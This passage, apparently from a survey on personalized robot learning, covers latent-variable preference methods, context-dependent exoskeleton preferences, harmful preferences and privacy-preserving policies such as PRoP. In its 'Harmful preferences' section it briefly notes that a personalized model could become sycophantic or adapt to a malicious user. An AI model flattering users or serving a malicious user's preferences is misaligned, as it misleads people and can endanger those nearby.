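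*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) used a latent variable to control a physical arm, but without comparisons. The arm was trained to help a person fold a T-shirt. An encoder compressed each demonstration into a single number that represented how tightly the arm stretched the cloth, and a language model then chose this number from a request such as "fold the cloth gently". The arm achieved the requested tightness more accurately than policies that took the words directly as input, especially when few demonstrations had labels. Another language model wrote the requests, so the study had no real users. It does show that one policy on a physical robot can produce a continuous range of styles from a latent variable, which VPL has yet to show.

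### Preferences that change

VPL infers z once and then keeps it fixed, but the same person may want different things in different situations. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) studied this with nine healthy adults. In the ankle study, participants evaluated 101 assistance patterns at each of three walking speeds, or 303 in all. In the elbow study, they lifted loads of different weights at different levels of muscle fatigue. Mapping one person's preferences across situations this thoroughly takes far more feedback than a home user would give.

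A reward model can account for walking speed if speed is part of the state s, because r(s, z) can then give different rewards at different speeds for the same z. Fatigue is harder to account for because the robot may not be able to measure it. If it can't, a tired user's answers would change for no visible reason, and the encoder would treat the new answers as mistakes.

In the cup example, the robot would adapt slowly to a change in the user's preference. Five answers for the fast carry bring the log-odds for "speed user" to 10. If the user then starts to prefer care, the robot needs five opposite answers just to return to 50%. It could adapt faster by halving the weight of all earlier answers each time a new one arrives. The first five answers would then give log-odds of 3.9, and a single opposite answer would lower the probability of "speed user" to 48%. But one mistaken answer would have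 the same effect.

Requests in words can make such changes easier. In *TacStyle*, the language model also receives the current value of the latent variable, so it can respond to "a bit more loosely than before". Repeating the request made the arm fold progressively more loosely, whereas with policies that took words directly as input, the folding soon stopped changing. A robot could similarly infer z from comparisons and then let the user adjust it in words.

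### Harmful preferences

A method that accurately learns what each user wants will also learn preferences it should not follow. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that a personalized model could become sycophantic or adapt to a malicious user. They discuss this mainly for language models and suggest that designers specify topics on which the system must not personalize. For a robot, the equivalent would be a limit on speed or force near people that holds for every value of z.

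They also suggest using the distribution over users to detect rare behaviour. An encoder could flag a z that is very unlikely under the prior, but rare preferences are often legitimate. Someone with an injured shoulder may want a care robot to move in a way that almost nobody else would choose. Common preferences can also be dangerous, for instance if most users want the robot to hurry with a hot drink. Fixed limits on what the robot may do are therefore safer than a test of how unusual the user's preferences are.

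### Privacy

*Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) points out that a personalized robot can reveal what it has learned about its owner even if the original training data is protected. Anyone with a copy of the personalized policy can run it and watch what it does.

The PRoP method makes the personal behaviour depend on a secret key, such as a password. A small network turns the key into a list of numbers, which multiply the signals inside the policy network. The policy learns to follow the user's preferences with the right key and to behave normally with a wrong key or none. Training includes wrong keys very close to the right one, so that an almost correct key does not reveal the preferences.

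In one test, 12 people each ordered a sandwich, and a robot arm assembled sandwiches using the right key, a random key and a key with one wrong bit. On average, PRoP revealed less about the participants' orders than two alternative designs, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of them. In simulation, one network could store the preferences of about 16 users before its performance began to decline.

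Fine-tuning a policy stores a user's private preferences in its weights, whereas with VPL they are in z and the answers used to infer it. The robot could encrypt z and the answers, or delete them when the user leaves, and a copy of the shared policy without z would not reveal which behaviour the user had chosen. Anyone who obtained both z and the policy could still reproduce that behaviour, which for a care robot might reveal where a person is in pain.

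Once PREC has assigned a person to a group, it needs to store much less about them than VPL does. With five groups, the assignment contains at most 2.3 bits of information, far less than VPL's latent variable z can hold.
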